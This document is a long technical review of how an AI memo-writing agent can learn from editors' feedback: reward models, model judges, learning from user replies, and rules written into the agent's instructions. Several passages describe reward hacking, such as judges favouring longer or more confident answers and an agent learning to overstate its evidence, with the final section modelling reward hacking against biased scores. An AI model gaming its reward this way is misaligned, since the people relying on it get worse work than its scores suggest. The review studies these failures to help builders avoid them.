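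Because nobody can list every standard an editor might hold, a builder can train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat each as one possible standard. The best pairs to ask the editor about are those for which each model makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

Researchers disagree on which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties in predicted reward, because their outcome is the most uncertain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and it matched or beat fixed ways of collecting data with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The first approach aims to improve the reward model, while the second aims to give the agent clear examples of better and worse work.

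Active selection may also gain nothing. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no advantage over random choice when training models directly on comparisons of their own fresh outputs. The paper's proposed explanation is that these outputs are already varied and modern models start with strong prior knowledge. The study covered one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it does not rule out gains elsewhere. The memo agent's builders could reasonably try active selection, since computing costs little compared with an editor's time. They should still choose some pairs at random, because a set of deliberately difficult pairs cannot show how well a model agrees with editors overall.

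### Turning comments into criteria

An editor who has spent 20 minutes on a memo usually has more to say than which one she prefers. In *AutoLibra* (2026), Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues turn such comments into criteria that a model can apply to any attempt:

1. A person looks through one attempt by the agent and comments on it, which takes less than five minutes in their experiments.
2. A language model splits the comment into single points. It links each point to something the agent did and marks it as praise or criticism.
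3. A model groups similar points into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. A model judge rates attempts on every criterion as good, bad or not applicable.

If an editor writes "clear recommendation, but the bus figures are from 2019", the comment yields one point of praise and one of criticism. That criticism and a colleague's complaint about old rent statistics in a housing memo might both fall under a criterion such as "uses current data".

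Two measures help to choose among sets of criteria. Coverage is the share of people's points that match one of the judge's ratings. Redundancy is the share of the judge's ratings that match nothing people mentioned. The method generates 20 sets, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the least redundant. Coverage levelled off at six to ten criteria, reaching 88% for two sets of web-browsing tasks and 60% for simulated social conversations. Coverage was less than five points lower on comments the researchers had held back. Removing the examples from each criterion cut coverage by up to 30%.

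The researchers also used the criteria to improve an agent that plays a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. Before each of three stages, people commented on 18 attempts, covering six of the game's 40 tasks. A model then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores on the criteria. The agent's success rate across all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, although the procedure did not directly optimize for success. In the third stage, the agent began to overthink and its performance dipped. Writing all 54 comments would take four and a half hours at five minutes each.

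Human reviewers agreed with more than 90% of the judge's ratings on average, but criteria built from comments miss some kinds of failure. On one set of web tasks, an earlier analysis had attributed 25% of failures to misreading the screen. AutoLibra missed this category because it works from the agent's visible behaviour. Similarly, if no editor complains about weak evidence, no criterion will cover it.

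### Having people calibrate a judge

Once a model judge has criteria, it can rate thousands of memos, but its ratings may be worthless. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters as its own judge on three preference datasets. The model picked the preferred response 49.6%, 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. Its activations contained information about which response people preferred, but its answers did not reflect it. Larger models make better judges, but a builder has to check that this holds for each task.

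In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe VeriFine, a system that asks people for help only when its AI judge has become the bottleneck. They tested it mainly on a driving model that plans a movement and gives reasons for it. The judge, Claude Opus 5, answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action is safe and whether the explanation refers to things visible in the scene. A small model trained to reproduce these answers does so about 300 times faster, and its scores serve as the reward for training the driving model.

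Every 150 training steps, the system also tests the driving model on a fixed set of scenarios, using a separate judge that never changes. If progress on this test stalls or no longer correlates with the training reward, the system asks people to score new cases produced by the latest driving model. An agent rewrites the judge's rubric to match their scores, and keeps a revision only if agreement improves on the new cases without falling much on the old ones. When the agent gets stuck, it shows people the remaining disagreements, and they can correct the rubric or their own scores.

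The first judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with people's on ordinary scenes (1 is perfect and 0 means no relation), but at only 0.07 on harder scenes, such as pedestrians entering the lane, which the system collected after the driving model had improved. That correlation rose to 0.74 after people helped recalibrate the judge on 179 hard cases.

The driving model scored 60.56 before training. Training that same original model separately with the first, second and third judges raised its score to 67.30, 70.59 and 71.61. Some of this gain came from using the judge to pick training examples. With randomly picked examples, the scores were 58.71, 65.32 and 68.53, so rewards from the first, uncorrected judge made the model slightly worse, and recalibrating the judge added almost ten points.

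VeriFine needs human work beyond its 612 calibration cases. Experts also checked the 2,134 scenarios in the fixed test and another 2,772 for the final evaluation. An institute that copied the method would need its own fixed set of memos with trustworthy judgments to tell whether a rising reward meant better memos.

### Why average agreement misleads

A judge can also have weak spots within a familiar set of cases, and a high average hides them. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* presents a method, UCoE, that tests for weak spots before adopting a judge. Its judge is a program that combines several criteria, each scored by a language model. To test candidate programs, UCoE takes a response and damages one property in a copy, for example by deleting required content or adding an unsupported claim. All the pairs with the same kind of damage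 form a family. If p is the share of pairs in a family for which the program picks the undamaged response, then

driving capacity = ¼ × (the lowest value of 2p − 1 in any family).

A program that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 0.25. The factor of ¼ makes the score a covariance between having a property and being selected, which determines how strongly selection favours that property.

Suppose one judge is right on 95% of pairs in three families and 51% in a fourth, while another is right on 78% in all four. The uneven judge has the higher average, 84%, but its driving capacity is 0.005, compared with 0.14 for the even judge. UCoE would choose the even judge. As an agent corrects the flaws its judge detects, the judge misses a growing share of those that remain. The uneven judge's accuracy could therefore fall towards 51%, while the even judge's would stay at 78% whatever the mix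 of families.

Agreement on easy pairs also matters little for selection. A better judge improves the outcome only when exactly one of two responses is adequate. If this is true of a fraction q of pairs, and a new judge raises accuracy on those pairs from a to b, the share of selected responses that are adequate rises by q × (b − a). With q = 20% and an improvement from 60% to 80%, the gain is four percentage points. A judge may agree with editors almost perfectly because most test pairs compare an excellent memo with a terrible one. That judge will be of little use if the agent's drafts are all close in quality.

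During use, the program finds one weakness in each draft, the agent repairs it, and the program decides whether to keep the repair and store a lesson from it. New programs replace the current one only if they do better on its weakest family and win more held-back comparisons than they lose. Across six open-ended benchmarks, a large model preferred UCoE's responses to unrevised ones 59.00% of the time when the agent used a small model and 57.19% when it used a larger one. Four other feedback methods, also limited to one revision, averaged between 45.0% and 51.5%, so a poor judge often made the answers worse.

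Driving capacity accounts for only part of the result. On one benchmark, starting from a random program instead of the one with the highest driving capacity lowered the preference from 58.30% to 56.70%. No people judged the responses. The method needs no human labels, but its developers had to decide which general kinds of damage to test. For the memo agent, editors could add their own kinds of damage and confirm that each damaged copy is worse.

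### Comparing a version with its parent

A judge model can also select which versions of an agent to keep. Some systems revise an agent's instructions or code and keep a change if the agent's score rises. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a model that compares the old and new versions' outputs on three examples and picks the better one each time. The new version enters the pool of versions if it wins at least as many comparisons as the old one.

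They tested several forms of this judge on 20 combinations of models and tasks, including question answering and fact checking. In every combination, at least one form matched or beat the original score-based system, but choosing the best form after seeing the results overstates how well the method works. One form, which changes its criteria every ten rounds, beat the original in 17 of the 20. Another, which ranks versions using only the judge's verdicts and no scores from labelled examples, beat it in only 12. Comparisons did better than single scores from the same judge in eight of ten code-related settings and tied in one.

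The system still used 12 to 30 labelled examples per task. Even where selection ran without them, the researchers used them to choose which version to test at the end. Most of the tasks had answers that a program could check, so the results do not establish that a model can choose between two versions of a memo writer. Liu and colleagues found that the method stops helping when the judge is weak at the task.

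### Generating programs that check the work

Some parts of an open-ended task can be checked if someone writes the check. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a verifier for each task before anyone has attempted it. The coding agent is given a list of the evidence that will be available to the verifier, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law and finance, and nine principles for writing fair checks. The evidence list matters because an agent attempting the task can write "the booking is cancelled" without cancelling it, so the verifier has to rely on the database over the message.

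On simulated customer-service tasks, agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of seven ordinary coding agents reached 0.73. Without the nine principles, agreement dropped to 0.25 because the agent wrote more checks and those checks rejected more correct work.

Even with the principles, the verifiers' main fault was that they were too strict. On a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In an improvement loop, random rejections of good work would mostly waste attempts, but consistent ones would do more harm. If a verifier requires every memo to put costs in a table, for example, the agent will learn to write tables. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their verifiers inside such a loop. People still supply the rules, most of which come from rubrics that experts wrote, and the correct solutions that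 can show when a verifier is too strict.

### Running without outside feedback

Two systems improve an agent without any outside verdicts. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both writer and judge. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares each pair several times. An answer's reward depends on how often it wins, and a comparison earns a reward if it agrees with the overall ranking. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the reward for consistent judging, it reached 54.50%.

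A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by always choosing the longer answer. SERL includes safeguards against known biases, such as swapping the order of answers and controlling for length. When the swapping was removed, the judge came to favour whichever answer appeared second, and without the length control, summaries soon grew beyond 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 otherwise. The system therefore depends on people to identify biases in advance. Ou and colleagues also used other models, not people, to evaluate the results.

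An evaluator can avoid some of these errors by examining what the agent did instead of only reading its answer. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, give the evaluator tools for this. In a budget task, for example, it opens the workbook's cells and recalculates the totals. The evaluator's findings guide changes to how the agent works and how the evaluator checks. A new checking procedure takes effect only if a fixed reviewer prefers its report whichever order the two reports are shown in. A new working procedure must produce a fresh output that wins the comparison.

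On 600 office-automation tasks, this raised the pass rate from 22.3% to 37.0%, compared with 42.6% for a system with access to the official scores. On banking tasks, it raised the rate from 35.1% to 49.5%, compared with 56.4% for the system with official scores. Self-checking thus achieved about 70% of the gain from official scores, though the two systems also used different search methods. Without changes to the evaluator, the office pass rate was 35.4%, so most of the benefit did not come from improving the evaluator. People still set the tasks' requirements and the rules for accepting changes. They also have to judge qualities such as whether a memo's advice is wise, which can't be checked by an operation like recalculating a budget's total.

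### 200 comparisons or 20,000

Suppose the institute can get 200 comparisons from its editors, about 133 hours of work. It can train the memo agent on them directly, or use them to calibrate a judge that then makes 20,000 comparisons, which would take the editors more than 13,000 hours.

The 200 comparisons provide at most about 73 bits of information about what the editors want, and the judge cannot add to that. Anything else in its verdicts comes from the model's existing knowledge of good memos, which may be extensive but includes the model's own errors.

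Suppose that clarity, structure or costs determine which memo is better in nine pairs out of ten, and that the judge is right on 80% of these pairs. In the rest, the better memo is the one whose evidence supports its recommendation, but the judge tends to favour the more confident memo and is right only 30% of the time. The judge's average accuracy is 75%, while the editors are right 84% of the time on each kind of pair.

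| What decides the pair | Editors' 200 comparisons | Judge's 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, structure or costs | 151 right, 29 wrong | 14,400 right, 3,600 wrong |
| Strength of the evidence | 17 right, 3 wrong | 600 right, 1,400 wrong |

The agent would learn far more about clarity and structure from the judge's verdicts than from the editors'. It would also learn to overstate its evidence, and using 200,000 comparisons would only reinforce the habit. A later section covers how far to optimize against such a learned score. Direct training is the better choice if the judge has no useful knowledge of the task, as with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, because the agent would learn nothing from 20,000 random verdicts.

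Checking the judge on 100 random pairs would probably not expose the problem. Since editors make mistakes too, a judge that is right 75% of the time would agree with them on about 67 pairs. Allowing for chance, that result fits any true accuracy from about 61% to 89%. Only ten of the pairs would concern evidence, and there is a more than 25% chance that the faulty judge would agree with the editors on at least five of them.

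The institute would do better to look for the weak spot first. It can take good memos and damage copies in one way each, for example by adding an unsupported claim or removing a cost. An editor can confirm in a few minutes that a copy is worse, and the judge's mistakes on these pairs show where to look. The 200 full comparisons could then go as follows:

- 60, with written comments, to revise the judge's rubric.
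- 40 on real pairs of the kind where the judge did worst. On 40 evidence pairs, the faulty judge would agree with editors about 15 times, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about 28 times.
- 40 on random pairs, to estimate overall agreement.
- 60 in reserve for when the agent has improved, because its new memos may contain errors that nobody could have calibrated the judge for at the start.

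If the revised rubric raises the judge's accuracy on evidence from 30% to 70%, 1,400 of the judge's 2,000 verdicts on those pairs will be right and 600 will be wrong. If accuracy stays near or below 50%, the institute should discard the judge's verdicts on evidence and leave those pairs to the editors.

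## Turning feedback into a changed agent

Suppose an editor reads the agent's memo on congestion charging and comments, "Before you recommend the charge, say what it would cost a night cleaner who has to drive." The agent could learn a narrow lesson about cleaners and road charges, or the general lesson that a memo should say who would lose from a policy before recommending it. But it learns neither until some procedure turns the comment into new weights or a new harness. Developers can retrain the model on the outputs people keep, train it on people's replies, split each reply into a verdict and a hint, or leave the weights alone and write the correction into the agent's memory, instructions or code.

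### Retraining on the outputs people keep

Curated retraining makes no use of the editor's words. People keep the outputs they like, and the next model learns to imitate those. This can happen without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, users enlarge the one they like best, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures, on which anyone can train a new model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where repeated rounds of this lead. Each round has three steps:

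1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A person keeps one of them. Her choice follows the noisy-choice formula from the section on forms of feedback, with her reliability set to 1 and r(x) as her reward for output x.
3. The next model trains to make the kept outputs as probable as possible. It never sees the rejected outputs or the reward.

When K is very large, one round changes the probability of each output x to

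current probability of x × exp(r(x)) / (current average of exp(r)).

After t rounds, the probability is therefore proportional to the original probability × exp(t × r(x)). The solution to the RLHF objective with penalty weight β is proportional to the original probability × exp(r(x)/β). So t rounds of curation are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t, and each further round lets the model move further from the original, although nobody has set a penalty.

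For any K of 2 or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of exp(r)) / exp(highest reward).

The average reward keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. If people's preferences stay fixed, the average reaches its maximum and the variance in reward falls to zero. The final model produces only the original model's best outputs, so it has lost most of its variety without gaining any new abilities.

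Suppose 20% of the agent's drafts say who would lose from a policy before recommending it, and this raises the reward by 1. An editor who sees one draft of each kind keeps the one that names the losers 73% of the time. If she chooses between two random drafts each time, the share of drafts that name the losers rises to 27% after one round, 70% after five and 98% after ten. The calculation assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the mix of drafts she kept, but a model trained on a few hundred memos would not do so. It also assumes that her preferences stay fixed, and a later section covers what happens when the agent changes them.

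Unintended traits spread too. Ferbach and colleagues found this with a generator of small pictures in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of a person. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was, the ten classes' shares of the pictures became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

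Developers can limit the drift by mixing in reference data, meaning examples that did not come from the current agent, such as real photographs or memos that people wrote. Let the ratio of curated to reference examples be λ to 1. If the first model matches the reference data, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting level in every later round. If λ is also below 1/(K − 1), the distance between the model and the reference data never exceeds

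−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The distance here is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. The condition on λ means curated examples must make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter when people choose among four options. In the picture experiment, with one-third curated data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off.

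Stabilizing training this way can prevent most of the improvement. If two-thirds of each round's training memos come from the original mix, in which 20% name the losers, the share of memos that name them settles at about 24% instead of approaching 100%. An institute would do better to use reference memos that already meet its standard.

The editor's remark about the night cleaner affects curated retraining only through which memo she chooses. She might keep another draft because it mentions low-paid drivers or because it is shorter. The model can learn her reason only if she repeatedly makes the same kind of choice while the drafts' other qualities vary.

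### Learning from the next message

People who use an agent often say what was wrong unprompted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user asked for another attempt and gave some feedback on the last one. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed satisfaction, so a system trained on conversations learns mostly from complaints.

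Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) turns conversations into pairs of better and worse answers. If the user commented on an answer, the model uses the comment to rewrite the answer, and RLHI treats the rewrite as better than the original. If the user did not comment, the model generates 64 answers, and a reward model scores them based partly on a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences inferred from past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

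The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no further reward model. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, DPO raises

log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π gives probabilities under the model in training, π₀ gives them under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the comparison formula again, with β × log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Training makes the better answer more probable, relative to where it started, than the worse one. Because the persona is part of the prompt, the model can learn different habits for different users.

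A judge model rated the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's answers above ChatGPT's originals 32.5% of the time. Training on user-guided rewrites raised this to 52.0%. A control version, whose rewrites were made without the user's comment or the first attempt, reached 46.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on what users had said. The comments mattered more for fit to the individual. The judge preferred the guided version's answers on this measure 62.5% of the time and the control's 54.6% when both had a persona. Ten people also judged 50 turns each and preferred the guided version to the untrained model 72.6% of the time.

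The comments needed heavy filtering. A rewrite had to score higher than the original on the persona-aware reward model, and the pair had to pass a general quality check. Without these filters, the model gained 2.5 points from training instead of 23.4. Variety among users also helped, since the model improved more with conversations from 1,268 people than with the same amount of data from ten. One weakness is that Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from the model they were training, so users' complaints did not always concern the answers they were paired with.

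Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the rewrite and the reward model. They rely on the fact that a language model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's complaint. After each follow-up message, the system does the following:

1. It puts the follow-up into the original prompt, as if the model had known it from the start.
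2. It goes through the answer the model actually gave and computes how probable each token would have been with this extra knowledge.
3. For each token, it takes log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).
4. Training makes tokens with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable, without the follow-up in the prompt.

A word whose probability falls from 20% to 5% gets a value of log(0.25) = −1.39. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative values. When the user instead changed the subject by asking for 27 × 4, all the values were close to zero. The system can therefore train on whole conversations without first identifying which messages contain feedback.

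Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one model's score on the AlpacaEval conversation test from 37.9 to 46.1, but lowered its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 9.0 to 7.8. A larger model from the same family improved on every test, though by less. Training the smaller model to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gain came from the users' follow-up messages.

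The method also adapts to individual users, at least simulated ones. For a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's preference was reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method does not distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to steer a model towards harmful behaviour.

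With RLHI, the comment about the night cleaner would lead the agent to rewrite the memo, perhaps with a paragraph on low-paid drivers before the recommendation. The rewrite then has to pass the filter. A reward model that gives confident memos higher scores might rate the original above the rewrite, and the system would then discard the editor's correction as noise. With the hindsight method, the words "We recommend" would be less probable so early in the memo given her comment. The agent would learn to hold back the recommendation but would learn less about what to write instead, because the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained adjusts only words in the answer, and the paragraph she wanted is not there.

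### Separating the verdict from the hint

"You should have checked the file first" tells an agent that it did badly and what it should have done. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, extract the two messages separately. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, and their system trains the model behind it while people use it. After each reply from the user:

1. A judge model reads the agent's action and the reply, and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote is the verdict.
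2. The judge decides whether the reply also contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint.
3. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and compares the agent's word probabilities with and without it, much as in the hindsight method.
4. A single training step combines both signals. The verdict makes the entire response more or less probable, and the hint changes the probabilities of particular words.

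The judge can give a verdict on every reply, but many replies, such as "thanks, looks good", contain no hint.

Hints can also destabilize training. A vague or irrelevant hint may shift the agent's word probabilities a lot, and training then makes large changes that don't help. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several candidate hints and choose the one that least changes the probabilities of the agent's likeliest words. They also cap the influence of any one word. On a larger model, choosing hints this way cut the average number of sessions needed from 16.1 to about 12.5. A possible drawback is that the rule could favour hints that would change the agent's behaviour very little.

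For the hints, the system compares the four most likely words at each position, including words the agent did not write. Training can therefore raise the probability of a better word directly, which addresses the gap in the hindsight method. The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn its users' preferences when the comparison covered four words, and 31.0 when it covered only the word the agent had written.

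A language model simulated those users. The first was a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, the second was a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the third was a teacher who wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

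| Method | Three users share a model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdict only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores memories, weights unchanged) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stores memories, weights unchanged) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were slow, presumably because they were rare. For a single user, training the weights was no faster than storing memories, but it was faster when three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a link between the three goals. A simpler reason may be that the system trains after every 16 samples, and three users supply 16 samples sooner than one. The preferences were so simple that a few lines of code could check them, unlike the editor's wish to know who would lose from a policy.

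The judge would respond to the editor's comment by voting −1 and writing a hint. The hint "mention night cleaners" would teach the agent the narrow lesson, while "say who would lose before recommending a policy" would teach it the general one. The editor never sees the hint, although it determines what the agent learns from her comment.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor corrects a single bad step by its coding agent when that step would barely affect the reward for a long task. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, the system inserts a hint listing the available tools just before that step. It computes the model's word probabilities with the hint, then trains the model to produce the same probabilities without it, for that step only. Training on the usual reward for the whole task continues alongside. Cursor constructs the hints itself.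 It used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but reports no comparison with a model trained without it. A later section covers how Cursor trained an earlier model, Composer 1.5, on users' reactions.

The memo agent might spend hours searching and reading before it outlines its argument. Cursor's method would insert the hint about low-paid drivers just before the outline, so training would not change how the agent searches.

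### Writing corrections into the harness

An editor's correction can also take effect without training, if someone writes it down where the agent will read it. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft did this. When a reviewer's comment on the agent's code described a mistake that was likely to recur, an engineer added a rule to an instruction file. Every coding agent on the team loaded the file at the start of each session and checked its work against a list before submitting it.

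Over four weeks the file grew from 5 to 18 general rules. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, and the rest came from automated reviewers, production errors and the agent's own analysis. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found that none recurred in 74 "session-exposures". That figure overstates the evidence, because it counts each of at most ten sessions once for every rule then in force. Nobody recorded whether a session gave the agent an opportunity to make the mistake, and there was no comparison group without the rules.

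Rules can also conflict. An early one required the agent to close every resource it opened, and a later one forbade it to close a certain kind of network connection. The team noticed the conflict during a code review and narrowed the first rule.

Cursor's code-review agent, Bugbot, drafts such rules itself. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it draws on developers' downvotes, their replies, and problems that human reviewers found and Bugbot missed. Bugbot tests each candidate rule on new code before the rule takes effect. It can switch a rule off if reactions turn negative, and developers can edit or delete it. More than 110,000 code repositories have turned on rule learning, producing over 44,000 rules, or about two for every five repositories. The post also reports that developers now fix nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot flags, up from 52%, but that improvement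 came from earlier experiments by Cursor's staff.

A rule can do harm that its author did not foresee. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory that too often asked for clarification when it already had the information it needed. They tested a new instruction, meant to reduce this, on 288 questions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of clarifying questions fell from 128 to 101, but the number of times the assistant failed to ask a necessary question rose from four to nine. With GPT-5.6, clarifying questions fell from 68 to 37, and failures to ask a necessary one rose from 17 to 24. Similarly, a rule to name the losers from every policy could lead the memo agent to invent losers for a proposal to extend library hours.

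Jiang and colleagues also used experts' corrections to improve the program that diagnoses why the assistant's answers fail. Experts gave the right diagnosis for 150 cases and explained their reasoning. A person then proposed one change at a time to the program's rules or its judge's instructions, naming in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same. They accepted three of the 12 changes they tried. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 they had held back.

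They also measured how much the results varied by chance. An edit that changed an instruction's wording but not its meaning changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two of the changes occurred in both runs. At that rate, such an edit would change about three of the 52 held-back cases, so the gain of five is encouraging but not conclusive. None of the assistant's proposed additions to its documentation has gone into the live system yet.

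Agents can also store corrections as separate memories and look them up later. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the agent turns critiques into guideline files. Before a new task, it lists the file names and opens those that seem relevant. In one example, its score rose from 0 to 9.2 out of 10 after one round of feedback. The method fails if the agent does not open the right file. A guideline saved as "congestion charge notes" would be little help with a memo on housing, because the agent would be unlikely to open it.

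Such a memory helps an agent more when it receives corrections than when it receives only reports of success or failure. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested their company's memory system on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, with four attempts at each. Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With memory, it succeeded in 10.3% when told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and in 17.0% when also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The corrections came from the benchmark and were always right, whereas an editor's would sometimes be wrong. The agent also met the same tasks again, so the gains do not show that it could apply the lessons to new ones. It did not apply them reliably either, since even with corrections it repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

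In most of these studies, experts or automated graders gave explicit corrections. An agent that has to infer preferences from edits may do much worse with real people than with simulated ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people revised AI-written summaries for children or for busy managers, a job much like the memo editor's. One version of the system showed the model the person's last five edits, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated editors, both beat a version without personalization after one edit. With 30 real people, only the running list led to improvement over ten summaries. Only eight people used that version, and all of them seemed to mostly delete sentences.

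One entry in the list recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter because the entry did not give the summary's length before and after the edit. The simulated editors' revisions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the real editors' revisions. These differences between simulated and real editors are a reason to doubt how well the rapid learning in *OpenClaw-RL* and the hindsight experiments would carry over to real users.

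For the night cleaner comment, the institute could add a rule such as "Before recommending a new charge or tax in a memo, state its cost to low-paid people who cannot avoid it." The editor can read this rule and say whether it is what she meant.

### How far one comment travels

The four procedures differ most in what happens after the editor has made her comment.

| Procedure | Feedback needed | Speed | Undoing it | Who is affected |
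|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated retraining | Many choices among outputs | Several rounds of training | Restore old weights | Everyone who uses the model |
| Learning from replies | Ordinary follow-up messages | 50 interactions for one simulated user, thousands of conversations for general gains | Restore old weights, or train on opposite feedback | Everyone who uses the model, less so with personas |
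| Verdict and hint | Ordinary replies and a judge model | 10 to 15 sessions with simulated users | As above | Everyone who uses the model |
| Harness edit | One approved correction | The next task | Delete the rule | Every agent that loads it |

Restoring old weights removes the unwanted lesson along with everything else the agent has learned since. Training in the opposite direction avoids this, but it takes more feedback and cannot undo the effect of one editor's comment alone. Deleting a rule from a file removes only that rule. *GRASP* (2026) stores an agent's learned behaviours as text documents for this reason, although it derives them from the agent's failures rather than from people's comments. It also limits the number of documents, so once the limit is reached, the agent has to remove one to add another. The limit matters because instructions take up space in every prompt, unlike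 changes to the weights.

A stored lesson can also help a model other than the one that learned it. In the bank-service experiment, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read memories accumulated by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet's rate also rose, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read Mistral's memories. An institute that switched to a new model could keep its file of editors' corrections, but it would have to repeat any training.

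The more widely a comment applies, the more it matters whether other editors agree with it. Suppose a colleague disagrees with the first editor and wants every memo to open with its recommendation, because councillors may read only the first paragraph. If the agent trains on both editors' replies, it may settle on an unpredictable compromise, and nobody will be able to find the conflict by looking at the weights. Personas or separate memories would let the agent follow each editor's preference, but the institute publishes only one version of each memo. In a shared file, the editors would see both rules and have to choose between them. The institute could therefore start with the file, and train only on corrections that the whole team has kept using for several months.

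## Deciding how hard to select

Once the institute can turn feedback into changes, it has to decide how strongly to favour whatever scores best. It could have the agent write two memos on congestion charging and publish the better one, or write a thousand and publish the top scorer. Stronger selection produces more of whatever the score measures, which includes more than quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Selecting for noise wastes effort, but selecting for bias also changes the agent, and enough of it can make the memos worse than they were at the start.

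### Best-of-N and the KL-regularised optimum

In best-of-N selection, the agent produces N outputs, and a reward model or a person picks the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the method needs no training and works with almost any model. Developers can also train the next version on the winners, as in curated retraining.

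The KL divergence between the winners and the agent's ordinary outputs measures how far selection moves the agent. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, that is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, or 2.65 bits after dividing by log 2. Selection typically makes a winning memo about six times as probable. It changes the agent less if the agent often repeats itself, and not at all if all 16 memos are identical.

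Training against a reward model aims at a slightly different target, the KL-regularised optimum. This is the agent that does best on the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus a KL penalty. From here on, β means the strength of selection. It is 1 divided by the penalty weight that earlier sections called β, so a larger β now means a larger change. At the optimum,

new probability of an output = old probability × exp(β × its reward) / (average of exp(β × reward)),

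where the average runs over the original agent's outputs. The agent has then moved by

β × (new average reward) − log(average of exp(β × reward)).

If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average reward rises by β and the KL divergence is β²/2. Setting β to 1.77 raises the reward as much as best-of-16 does, but with a KL divergence of 2.25 bits instead of 2.65. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that nobody can sample from this optimum directly, because that would require adding up the rewards of every possible continuation of a text. Reinforcement learning approximates it, as does their variant of best-of-N, which draws a new random N for each prompt.

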